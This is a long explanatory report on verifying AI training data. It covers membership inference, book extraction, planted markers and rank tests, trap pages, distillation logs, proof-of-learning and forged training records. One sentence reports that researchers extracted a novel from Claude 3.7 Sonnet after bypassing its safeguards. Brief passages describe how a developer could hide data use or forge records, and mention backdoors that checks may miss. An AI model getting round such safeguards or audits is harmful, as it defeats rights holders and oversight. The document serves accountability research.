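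Testing many documents together helps far more than refining the test for one. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With only the published checkpoint from before the final stage as a reference, the test needed 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles could easily supply its half of each pair, but it would find it much harder to supply the other half, a similar article that the developer certainly did not use. The comparison is necessary because papers from the preprint site arXiv that the researchers had not added also became easier for the model to predict, since it had trained on other arXiv papers. This change was larger than the effect of adding a paper. The newspaper could solve the problem by planting random strings in its articles before publication, since the strings it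 did not choose would provide the comparison.

In many countries, a plaintiff in a civil case only has to show that copying is more likely than not, and a 78% chance would meet that standard. It seems reasonable to let such a result support other evidence, such as a crawler's visits or an employee's message. But the 78% depended on a perfect twin and on the assumption that the developer had used 10% of the claimants' work. If the developer had used 1%, the same test would produce about 31 correct accusations and 99 false ones.

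### Text that a model reproduces

Plaintiffs in the copyright cases usually rely on verbatim extraction, in which a model reproduces a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence, because it does not require a comparison model. There are too many plausible texts for a model to arrive at the right one by luck. They put the false positive rate at roughly

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

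where |P| is the number of attempts and |U| is the number of texts that could plausibly have appeared instead. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and there were only two plausible choices for each. That makes about 10^15 possible passages, so even a million attempts would have about a one in a billion chance of producing the right one. The formula assumes that all the alternatives are about equally likely, which is only a rough approximation. It fails for predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

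Both the length and the wording of the match matter. Authors have cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but a model could learn a book's plot from Wikipedia. The tester also has to make sure the chatbot isn't copying the text from a live web search.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 recovered most of the text of entire books from some models. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial systems. They recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's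 Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the whole book after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

Nobody could piece together a whole novel from reviews and quotations, so these results show that the developers trained on the book's text. They don't show where the copy came from or what else was in the data. Proving that the developers used a particular file requires records.

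The Munich Regional Court relied on evidence of this kind when it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. The court compared the lyrics with the models' output and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that the memorised text in the weights was itself a copy under copyright law, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover it.

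A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures. The two cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence, so the rulings may not conflict. But a rights holder in Munich who shows that a model can reproduce a work may now establish both that the developer trained on the work and that the model contains an illegal copy of it. OpenAI could appeal the Munich ruling.

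### Why silence proves nothing

Failure to extract any of a book's text from a model is very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most of the books, and famous books are much more likely to be memorised because the web contains so many copies and quotations. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training documents that LiRA had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

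A negative result from membership inference adds almost as little. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used a document, and runs the simplest test from the OLMo experiment. The test misses 96.2% of the documents used and gives a negative result for 99% of those not used. A negative result therefore lowers the chance to 49.3%, or to about 41% with the best version of the test.

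When a model fits its training data perfectly, a high loss on an example can be evidence that the model did not train on it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 1% of images with the highest loss were all images the model had not trained on. The model had trained on a small dataset many times, until it classified every training image correctly. A large language model typically trains on a pretraining document only once or a few times and can still predict it badly afterwards.

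The evidence also fades as training continues. Documents that Banaei and colleagues added in the first 4,000 steps, about a sixth of the stage, kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the institute's own recipe left 89% of the average effect, but that recipe was not designed to hide anything. A developer that wanted to conceal its use of a collection could train on it early, remove duplicates, paraphrase it first, or block the model from reproducing long passages.

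Tests on whole collections miss much less, so a negative result from one is stronger evidence. If the test detects use 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a negative result lowers an initial 50% suspicion to about 17%. But that figure requires a reference model close to the exact twin, which for a closed model only the developer can supply, and it assumes the developer did not try to defeat the test. It also applies only to the collection tested. The exclusion claims that matter most, such as Anthropic's about pirated books, are much broader, and a verifier may not have a list of the works they cover.

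## Markers planted in data, and access logs kept by data owners

Tests on a finished model are unreliable mainly because outsiders cannot tell how the model would have behaved without the disputed document. A data owner can avoid this problem by planting a marker before publishing, a random string that the owner adds to its pages and looks for later. Publishers have long used a similar method. Mapmakers drew streets that did not exist and dictionaries listed invented names, which exposed rivals who copied them (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024, *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*). A model does not display its sources the way a copied map does, so finding the marker takes a statistical test.

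### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership inference as proof, accept a test that works like this:

1. The owner lists N equally likely strings, draws one at random and records the draw.
2. It publishes the string in its pages, for example in a hidden HTML element that crawlers collect but readers never see.
3. After a developer releases a model, the owner measures the model's loss on all N strings and sorts them from lowest to highest.
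4. It looks up the rank of its own string.

Suppose a news site draws one string from a list of 1,000, and a developer trains a model without the site's articles. The model will still predict some of the 1,000 strings better than others, through quirks of its training. But the site made its draw without knowing about those quirks, so its string is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, and the chance that it comes in the top ten is 1%. In general, if the string was not in the training data,

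P(rank r or better) = r/N

and slightly less if some strings tie. If the site's string comes first, either the model trained on it or a 1-in-1,000 coincidence has happened.

The site can therefore state its false positive rate without retraining the model or knowing anything about the developer's data. A model might by chance predict one of the strings unusually well, which would undermine an ordinary test, but the site had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that string.

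The formula holds only if the draw is random and nothing else in the training data depends on it. A hidden string of gibberish, unlike the name "Harry Potter", meets the second condition because nobody will quote it or write about it. The owner should also be able to prove which string it drew and when, since otherwise it could test the model first and then claim whichever string scored best. The owner could prove this by lodging a hash of the string with a third party before publication.

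A large N matters when many owners run the test. If 10,000 sites each use 1,000 strings and accuse a developer only when their own string comes first, about ten would accuse an innocent developer by chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random nine-digit number, which gives a billion possibilities. If each site compared its number with 999,999 others from that range, the expected number of false accusations across all 10,000 sites would be 0.01.

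A positive result shows that the string was in the training data, but not which page it came from. Another site may have copied the article along with its hidden string, and an unscrupulous owner could post its own marker somewhere that developers are free to crawl.

### How many copies a model needs

The formula limits false accusations but does not give the probability of detecting a developer who did use the data. That probability depends on how well the model memorises the marker, and the experiments differ on how many copies memorisation requires.

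Meeus and colleagues added a marker, which they call a copyright trap, to each of 7,500 public-domain books in the training data for CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. Each trap was a sequence of 25, 50 or 100 tokens repeated up to 1,000 times. They then tested whether they could tell the traps from similar sequences they had left out. The table gives the AUC of their best test for the traps that another model, Llama 2, had written.

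| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Two published tests had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524 on books without traps, so the longest traps did improve detection. But 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. A novelist could not hide that much text in a printed book, but a website could. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that the crawler software behind Common Crawl picks up a trap from an invisible part of a page. Meeus and colleagues did not use the rank test, and an AUC measured over hundreds of traps does not give a single owner a false positive rate.

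Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) got much better results in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, which uses essentially the same logic as the rank test. They put the same string of random characters at the end of many documents and compared the model's loss on it with the loss on other random strings. When they put an 80-character string in 256 documents and increased the training data up to 12 billion tokens, the marker grew weaker in a model with 70 million weights but stayed strong in one with 410 million.

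Wei and colleagues also found a natural experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Its training data included posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and some posts contained hashes, which look like random strings. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. One long hash stood out by ten standard deviations with only 12 occurrences, while shorter ones needed more than 100 occurrences. Two long hashes that occurred many times within a single document gave weak results, so an owner should probably spread a marker over many pages.

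A string repeated 90 times was detectable in BLOOM, but a medium-length trap repeated 100 times was not detectable in CroissantLLM. The tests and the strings differed, but the main reason is probably that CroissantLLM trained on far more data for its size, about 2,300 tokens per weight compared with about two for BLOOM. This ratio varies widely among commercial models. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 per weight for the 8-billion-weight version and 37 for the 405-billion-weight version. A marker may therefore be detectable in a company's largest model but not in its small ones.

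In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The models memorised a text less well when it made up a smaller share of the training data, and could forget it if it appeared only early in training. The paper advises developers to enlarge their datasets and put sensitive data first, to reduce the risk that a model leaks private or copyrighted text. A developer who follows this advice in good faith will also weaken any markers in the data.

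### Unmarked archives and filtered markers

An owner can mark only data it has not yet published. A newspaper can add marker strings to its whole archive tomorrow, but the copies that crawlers made last year have none, and developers can keep using those copies indefinitely. Like LiRA, the rank test requires the model's loss.

Developers routinely delete duplicate text when they clean training data. This can remove a marker even when they aren't looking for it, because markers work by repetition. Most deduplication compares whole documents and would leave a short string in place. Removing repeated passages within documents takes a lot of computation on terabytes of text, though a developer who wants to hide its use of the data may do it anyway. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a marker instead of exact copies, to make them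 harder to filter out.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts as markers. Its main example is Heritage Pie, a dish from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model wrote many different documents about the pie, so no long phrase recurred. The test compares the model's loss on the true version of the invention with its loss on 1,000 altered versions, such as a pie from France. In models with 160 million weights trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough for a significant result. The documents passed a filter that was designed to catch markers and removed both random strings and repeated passages of ordinary text. Investigators can also test for the marker through a chat window by asking where Heritage Pie comes from.

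To use this method, a newspaper or an encyclopedia would have to publish falsehoods. The method can also violate the second condition of the rank test. If a food blog repeats the false claims about Heritage Pie, a model can learn them from the blog without training on the owner's pages.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid both problems by hiding the marker in the choice of words. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and have a language model lightly edit the dataset so that the two words of each pair appear in the same example more often. To test a model, they ask it to write 20,000 quiz questions and check whether the secret pairs appear together more often than the pairs they did not draw. As in the rank test, the false positive rate is known because the secret pairs were drawn at random.

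Huang and colleagues tested the method on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for the best other method that used only the model's written output. It also worked when the marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. However, the models trained on the data three times, and the researchers have not shown that the method works for pretraining, where a model may see each page once among trillions of tokens.

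### Many owners testing one model

Most experiments involve one owner, but a commercial model may be trained on data from thousands of owners, several of whom have planted markers. *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods for marking image datasets, and in some tests several owners used the same method with different settings. It also tested an outsider, an owner whose marked dataset the developer did not use. The table shows how often four of the methods gave a positive result for a test image, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

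| Method | Owner whose data was used: one owner | Same, five owners | Outsider: one owner | Same, five owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBWP | 84.0% | 87.5% | 6.9% | 84.7% |
| EnTruth | 94.0% | 59.6% | 6.7% | 54.7% |
| AdvWM | 68.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% | 43.3% |
| DiagnoB | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 14.7% |

With one owner, all four methods distinguish fairly well between a developer who used the owner's images and one who didn't. With five, UBWP produces a positive result for the outsider almost as often as for an owner whose images the developer used. UBWP adds a visual pattern to some images and gives them random wrong labels, so that the pattern later makes the model's answers erratic. Ren and colleagues suspect that a model trained on several such patterns learns what they have in common and reacts to the outsider's pattern too. When the owners used different methods, most of these false positives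 disappeared, although one method, SleepAgent, still reached a false positive rate of 34.5% for the outsider.

Methods like UBWP compare a model's responses to marked and unmarked images. This tests whether the model reacts to a kind of pattern, which is weaker evidence than showing that it trained on one owner's pattern. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a marking method adapted from earlier work correctly identified a model trained on the marked images, but also flagged models trained on entirely different datasets. For one of those models, the calculated probability of getting such a result by chance was 10^-49. The likely reason is that images with the same pattern look alike to almost any model, so the calculation ruled out random variation but not a similarity that exists without training on the marked images.

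The rank test compares the owner's marker with others of the same kind, which protects it against models that have become receptive to random strings in general. Such a model has lower loss on all 1,000 strings, so the owner's string gains no advantage. However, the test can then miss violations. Wei, Wang and Jia found this when they marked text by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. As more owners did the same, the model also became familiar with the unused versions, and each owner's marker became harder to detect. Long random strings hardly interfered with one another, which is a good reason to prefer them.

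Individual artists face a separate difficulty because they own a tiny share of any dataset and so can mark very little of it. Seven of the ten methods that Ren and colleagues tested on image classifiers stopped working when the marked share fell from 1% to 0.1%.

### Markers in hazardous data

Hausenloy and colleagues propose using markers to keep dangerous information, such as details useful for making weapons, out of training data. People who publish such information would put a unique string in each document and register the string with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers which strings to look for, and developers would have to scan their training data and remove every document that contained one.

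A marker used this way is a label that lets an honest developer comply easily, by searching for an exact string instead of judging whether each document is dangerous. But a dishonest developer who knows the strings can delete them and keep the documents. A regulator could deal with this by registering one string for filtering and planting a second, secret one for the rank test. The test could still miss a hazardous dataset that is small and appears only once in the training data, because markers are hardest to detect under those conditions. A summary written from the documents would also contain neither string.

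### Trap pages

Owners can also gather evidence from their own server logs, without testing a model. A log can show that a program fetched a page, which is called access. If a chatbot repeats something that only that page said, the owner has evidence of retrieval, meaning the chatbot looked up the page to write its answer. Neither access nor retrieval is training, because neither changes the model's weights.

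In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three data-scraping companies in federal court in New York. According to its complaint, Reddit had published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's engine could produce the contents. If the post was as isolated as Reddit says, this is strong evidence that the engine retrieved the contents through Google's search results. The test doesn't show that Perplexity trained a model on the post, since a few hours is too short to train and release a large model. Perplexity replied that it does not train AI models on such content and only summarizes and cites Reddit discussions.

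Cloudflare had run a similar test that August. It bought new web domains that no search engine had indexed, added robots.txt files that disallowed all crawlers, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to an undeclared one that was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and made 3 to 6 million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped.

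A Perplexity spokesman called the report a sales pitch (Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers) and said its screenshots showed that no content had been accessed. Perplexity later said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's own, and that a program fetching a page because a user asked about it is not a crawler. The BrowserBase claim disputes Cloudflare's traffic figures but does not explain the answers about the new domains. In saying that user-requested fetches are not crawling, Perplexity was arguing about what robots.txt should cover and largely conceding that it had accessed the pages. Neither company presented evidence about training.

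A trap page could also be used to test for training. If a site gave each crawler a different random string, its log would record which company had collected which string, and a rank test on that company's next model could show whether the string had reached the training data.

### Account logs and distillation

Companies that sell access to a model keep more detailed logs than websites do, because customers have accounts and the company can record every prompt and answer. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It relied on IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms to link accounts to companies.

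If the attribution is right, the logs establish access on a very large scale. They don't record what happened to the answers afterward, so the claim that the companies trained on them is inferred from the pattern of use. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable as training data but of little use to most customers. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The inference is strongest for MiniMax, whose 13 million exchanges are hard to explain otherwise. It is weakest for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 could have come from testing a competitor's product. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

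In principle, Anthropic's logs could support a stronger test. Claude's answers are partly random, so each logged answer is one of many that Claude might have given to the same prompt. Anthropic could generate 999 more answers with the same model and settings, then rank all 1,000 by their loss in the accused company's model, whose weights are often public. If the company had not trained on the logged answer, that answer would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. One exchange would be weak evidence, but a small shift towards lower loss across millions of them would be hard to explain unless the company had trained on the answers. Anthropic's February account relied on the logs but did not include such a test. A company that expected one could have another model rewrite the answers before training on them, which would weaken the signal and might remove it.

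## Checking a developer's record of the training run by repeating parts of it

A developer's record of its training run might show that its list of training data is complete. A finished model, a planted marker or a server log can't show this, though each can help show that the developer used a particular document. Training turns random starting weights into the finished model through a long series of small updates. If a verifier could confirm that the declared data produced every update, that would rule out undeclared data.

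A verifier can check a training transcript (the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints) by replay, which means repeating sampled parts of the run and allowing for small differences. Researchers turned to replay because repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights has two problems. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government doing this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it supervised. The final weights also would not match, because training chips rarely carry out a long calculation in exactly the same way twice.

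### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first well-known replay scheme, designed to settle disputes over who trained a model rather than what data it was trained on. If a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it, only the real owner should have a record of the training. The scheme would also let a company that rents strangers' computers check that the computers did the work.

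The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals during the run. It also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The developer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for it, because the published hashes prevent the developer from substituting other data later.

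The verifier first checks the starting weights. A new model starts from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, and a standard statistical test can check whether the starting weights look like such numbers. For one of the two image classifiers that Jia and colleagues used, the test could detect training after about seven updates, and for the other after one. If the run started from an existing model, the developer also needs a record for that model, and so on back to a random start. Under this rule, the makers of Bielik could not complete their record unless Mistral supplied one for the model they had fine-tuned.

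Next, the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the following k updates with the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The record passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the set of weights the verifier computed, W is the set the developer saved, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass over the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a false record would probably contain sudden jumps.

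### Why a replay does not match exactly

The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A training chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that traces the variation to auto-tuning, in which the software times several methods just before a calculation and picks the fastest. Each method may add the numbers in a different order.

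The difference between the replay and the original is almost invisible after a single update, but it grows as one update builds on another. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10 images for 78,000 updates. They divided the error by the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts, so an error near 1 means the replay ended up about as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

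| What the verifier repeats | Error |
|---|---|
| One update | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with software set to repeatable operations | 0.569 |

The repeatable operations slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help with a larger classifier. Repeating shorter stretches of training worked better. When the verifier started from a new checkpoint for each pass over the data (390 updates), the error stayed far below 1. Many developers already save checkpoints that often, so the scheme need not add much storage.

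### False records that pass

Proof-of-learning caught the forgeries that its designers tried, but they could not prove that it would catch others. A year later, the same seven researchers and Congyu Fang found forgeries that it missed. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes false records that took a small fraction of the computing needed for honest training. Some passed even when the verifier repeated every update.

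One weakness is that the verifier has to choose a tolerance. If it is too tight, honest developers fail, and if it is too loose, false updates pass as rounding noise. Rounding noise also varies during a run, so a fixed tolerance will be too loose for some updates. Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance proportional to the size of each update stopped every forgery known at the time. They could not show that this tolerance was the best possible, because nobody has a good model of how rounding noise affects training.

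A developer who knows that the verifier will repeat only the largest updates can falsify the others without this check catching it. Choosing updates at random removes this advantage, but the verifier may still miss a few false updates among many thousands.

The last weakness concerns records forged after training from the finished weights. Proof-of-learning assumes that forging one takes at least as much work as training the model. Fang and colleagues found that proving this assumption would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning. They suggest that developers commit to a dataset before training.

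Proof-of-learning was also designed for a different purpose than checking claims about data. It only has to defeat a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding something in its dataset has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to conceal what it used. The developer also has the complete original log, while the thief has only the final weights.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

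Choi and colleagues designed a protocol for this harder problem. It works as follows.

1. The developer fixes its dataset and computes a random seed from it. A seed is a number that determines every "random" choice a program makes.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. The last documents in the order become a held-out set, which the developer does not train on.
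3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints and gives the verifier the transcript.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed from the declared data and confirms that it produces the declared starting weights and order.
5. For each segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model shows traces of the data declared for that segment.
6. The verifier also looks for segments where the weights moved unusually far or the loss on the held-out set jumped.
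7. The verifier replays every suspicious segment, along with a few chosen at random.

The formula for the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining the hashes end to end, and r is a number that the developer may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one letter in one document gives a different seed, and so different starting weights and a completely different order. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset with pirated books and afterwards wants to present one without them. The clean dataset produces an order that the real checkpoints do not fit. Choi and colleagues argue, though they do not prove, that a developer could find a second dataset that fits only by guessing, which would take an impractical number of attempts.

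The test in step 5 relies on the fact that a language model predicts the text it has just trained on slightly better than other text. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out set − loss on d

where d is a document and W is a checkpoint. Suppose that before a segment the average held-out loss is 3.20 and the document's loss is 3.21, so M is −0.01. After the segment, the held-out loss is 3.18 and the document's loss is 3.10, so M is 0.08. The jump of 0.09 suggests that the developer trained on the document during that segment. One document would prove little, but a segment contains a great many, and their jumps should be largest at the first checkpoint after the segment. The verifier also has what outsiders with a finished model lack, a checkpoint from just before the data went in.

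The verifier can use the same measure to put an upper limit on the fraction of the declared data that the developer skipped. It first finds the level that 10% of held-out documents' jumps fall below, then calculates the share of the segment's declared documents whose jumps also fall below it. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them will be below the level. Dividing the share by 10% gives the limit. If the developer skipped half of a segment, and 1% of the documents it did use fall below the level, the total share is 5.5% and the limit is 55%. A high limit is consistent with skipping but doesn't prove it, so the verifier has to replay the segment to find out.

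### What the tests caught, and what they missed

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText. They saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 updates, then simulated several kinds of false report.

| False report | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different runs | The weights moved unusually far at the join, and the later model had no memory of data from before it |
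| Inventing checkpoints between real ones | The invented checkpoints lacked the peak in memorization for their declared data |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The limit on skipped data rose, and closely tracked the true amount |
| Adding 50% more data of the same kind to a segment | The weights moved unusually far, and a replay could confirm the mismatch |
| Adding 5% more data of a different kind, computer code | The same |

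The memorization test could not detect either addition, because a verifier cannot measure how well a model has memorized undeclared documents. Only the size of the weight change revealed the additions. A developer might keep the weight change normal by dropping an amount of declared data equal to what it added, but the limit on skipped data should then rise.

Choi and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The developer, EleutherAI, publishes the exact order of their training data. The memorization peak became clearer as the models grew, which is encouraging for tests on much larger ones. The peak weakened towards the end of training, when developers usually shrink the updates. For the smallest model, the jumps for declared and other data nearly overlapped by the last checkpoints. For the largest of the three, the effect was still clear at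 the end, even when the test used 0.1% of the data.

Apart from replay, running the tests requires about 1.3% of the computing used for the original run. The verifier measures loss four times, each on a 1% sample, and measuring loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. Replaying a single segment of the GPT-2 run would take 1/18 of the computing used for the original training, or 5.6%, which is about four times as much as all the other tests.

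The protocol is weakest against small amounts of undeclared data. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the smaller addition in the experiment was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 250 books. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, since both may involve much less data. If a developer added such data to just one of the 18 segments, a verifier who replayed two at random would pick that segment only 11% of the time, and even then the difference might be smaller than the rounding noise. Choi and colleagues also say the protocol may miss small direct edits to the weights and false reports of training settings.

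The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed has to come from a dataset that exists before training. When data arrives in large instalments, developers can compute a new seed for each one, but this doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where every batch depends on the model's most recent outputs. Since reinforcement learning is now a major part of training, a verifier could use this protocol to check at most the pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning of a current model.

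### Forging and claims of deletion

A transcript can replay correctly and still list the wrong data. Suppose a model has a single weight, 1.00, and a learning rate of 0.1. The developer trains it on a batch of two examples whose gradients are 2 and 4. The average is 3, so the weight falls by 0.3 to 0.70. Two other examples with gradients of 1 and 5 would also have moved it to 0.70, so the new weight doesn't show which pair the developer used.

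A developer could keep the real checkpoints in its transcript but replace the data it used with other data, chosen so that every update still replays within the tolerance. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Forging is possible because the update in ordinary training depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and many batches have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that, under realistic assumptions about how developers collect data, substitute batches exist for any tolerance above zero if the batches are large enough. They also produced approximate substitutes for standard models and datasets.

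Forging matters most when a developer claims to have deleted data. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. A developer can respond by retraining the model without the person's data, which is reliable but expensive, or by adjusting the weights until they resemble those of a retrained model. Thudi and colleagues argue that this resemblance does not prove deletion. If a developer could have reached the same weights with or without the person's data, the original model already resembles one trained without it, and the developer could claim to have deleted the data without changing anything.

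A training log does not solve the problem, because the developer holds the original and can replace the few entries that involve the person's data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make that an auditor can check is that it carried out a particular deletion procedure. The auditor has to examine the procedure as well as its result. A log written afterwards would therefore not have settled Paravision's claim that its new face recognition model used no data from Ever's users. Paravision would have had much better evidence if it had lodged a commitment to the new dataset with an outsider before training.

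Forging is harder in practice than in theory. Suliman and colleagues repeated training steps on several kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind language models, to measure ordinary rounding noise. The errors left by published forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so a verifier who sets the tolerance no higher than the noise would reject those forgeries. Earlier demonstrations used tolerances that looked small but had not been compared with the noise.

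Other researchers, whom Suliman and colleagues cite, argue for a tolerance of zero because computer arithmetic is deterministic if the operations happen in the same order. They also proved that the existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues accept that a zero tolerance may be right for sensitive uses such as medical data, but only if the verifier has the original hardware and software, since an honest developer would otherwise fail.

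Suliman and colleagues also studied whether exact forgeries could exist in simple networks. The equations have infinitely many solutions, but a forger needs one that is valid data, such as an image whose pixel values are whole numbers between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible, and call for more research on stronger attacks. A tight tolerance makes forgery difficult, and the data-dependent seed makes it harder, because removing a person's documents from the declared dataset also changes the declared order.

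### Training Witnesses

In the protocols so far, the verifier replays parts of the run, often long afterward, on other machines and from large checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) moves the replay to the developer's own machine during training. Liu and Sharma mainly want to let machine learning researchers trust one another's results without repeating expensive runs, and they have set up a public leaderboard for certified runs. A regulator could also use the method.

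The developer installs a protected program alongside its training software. For every update, this program adds an entry to a record:

1. Before the update, it stores a fingerprint of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimizer state (the running averages that training software carries from one update to the next) and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it stores fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
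3. It computes a random number from the entries so far, and this selects the update for replay with a probability of 1%.
4. If it selects the update, it runs the declared training step again on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed.

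The choice in step 3 depends on entries that the developer can no longer change, so the developer does not know in advance which updates will be checked. Each update must also start from the weights and optimizer state that the previous one ended with. This lets the method address completeness, because extra training between two entries would break the chain. Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the declared training program, because a developer could otherwise hide data inside it.

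The program records a fingerprint of the weights after every update because saving billions of weights each time would be far too slow. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix of random directions and hashes the result. Altering a few weights will almost always change the fingerprint. To leave it unchanged, a developer would have to alter many weights in a coordinated way.

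Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. They measured this on two processors over about 100 million tokens. The largest developers use tens of thousands of processors and trillions of tokens, and nobody has yet shown that the figures hold at that scale.

In tests of false reports, Liu and Sharma's system caught added, removed and substituted data with near certainty whenever the amount was large enough, according to earlier studies, to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method did poorly on added data in the same comparison. Liu and Sharma's system also records each batch as the run uses it, so it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance. This might let it handle reinforcement learning, but they tested only ordinary language-model training.

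### What outsiders can confirm

What the record certifies depends on how much the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|
| The data, training code and weights | Which data the run used, and that a given text was not in it |
| The weights only | That a given text, such as a test question, was not in the data |
| Access through a website or programming interface | Nothing about the training data |

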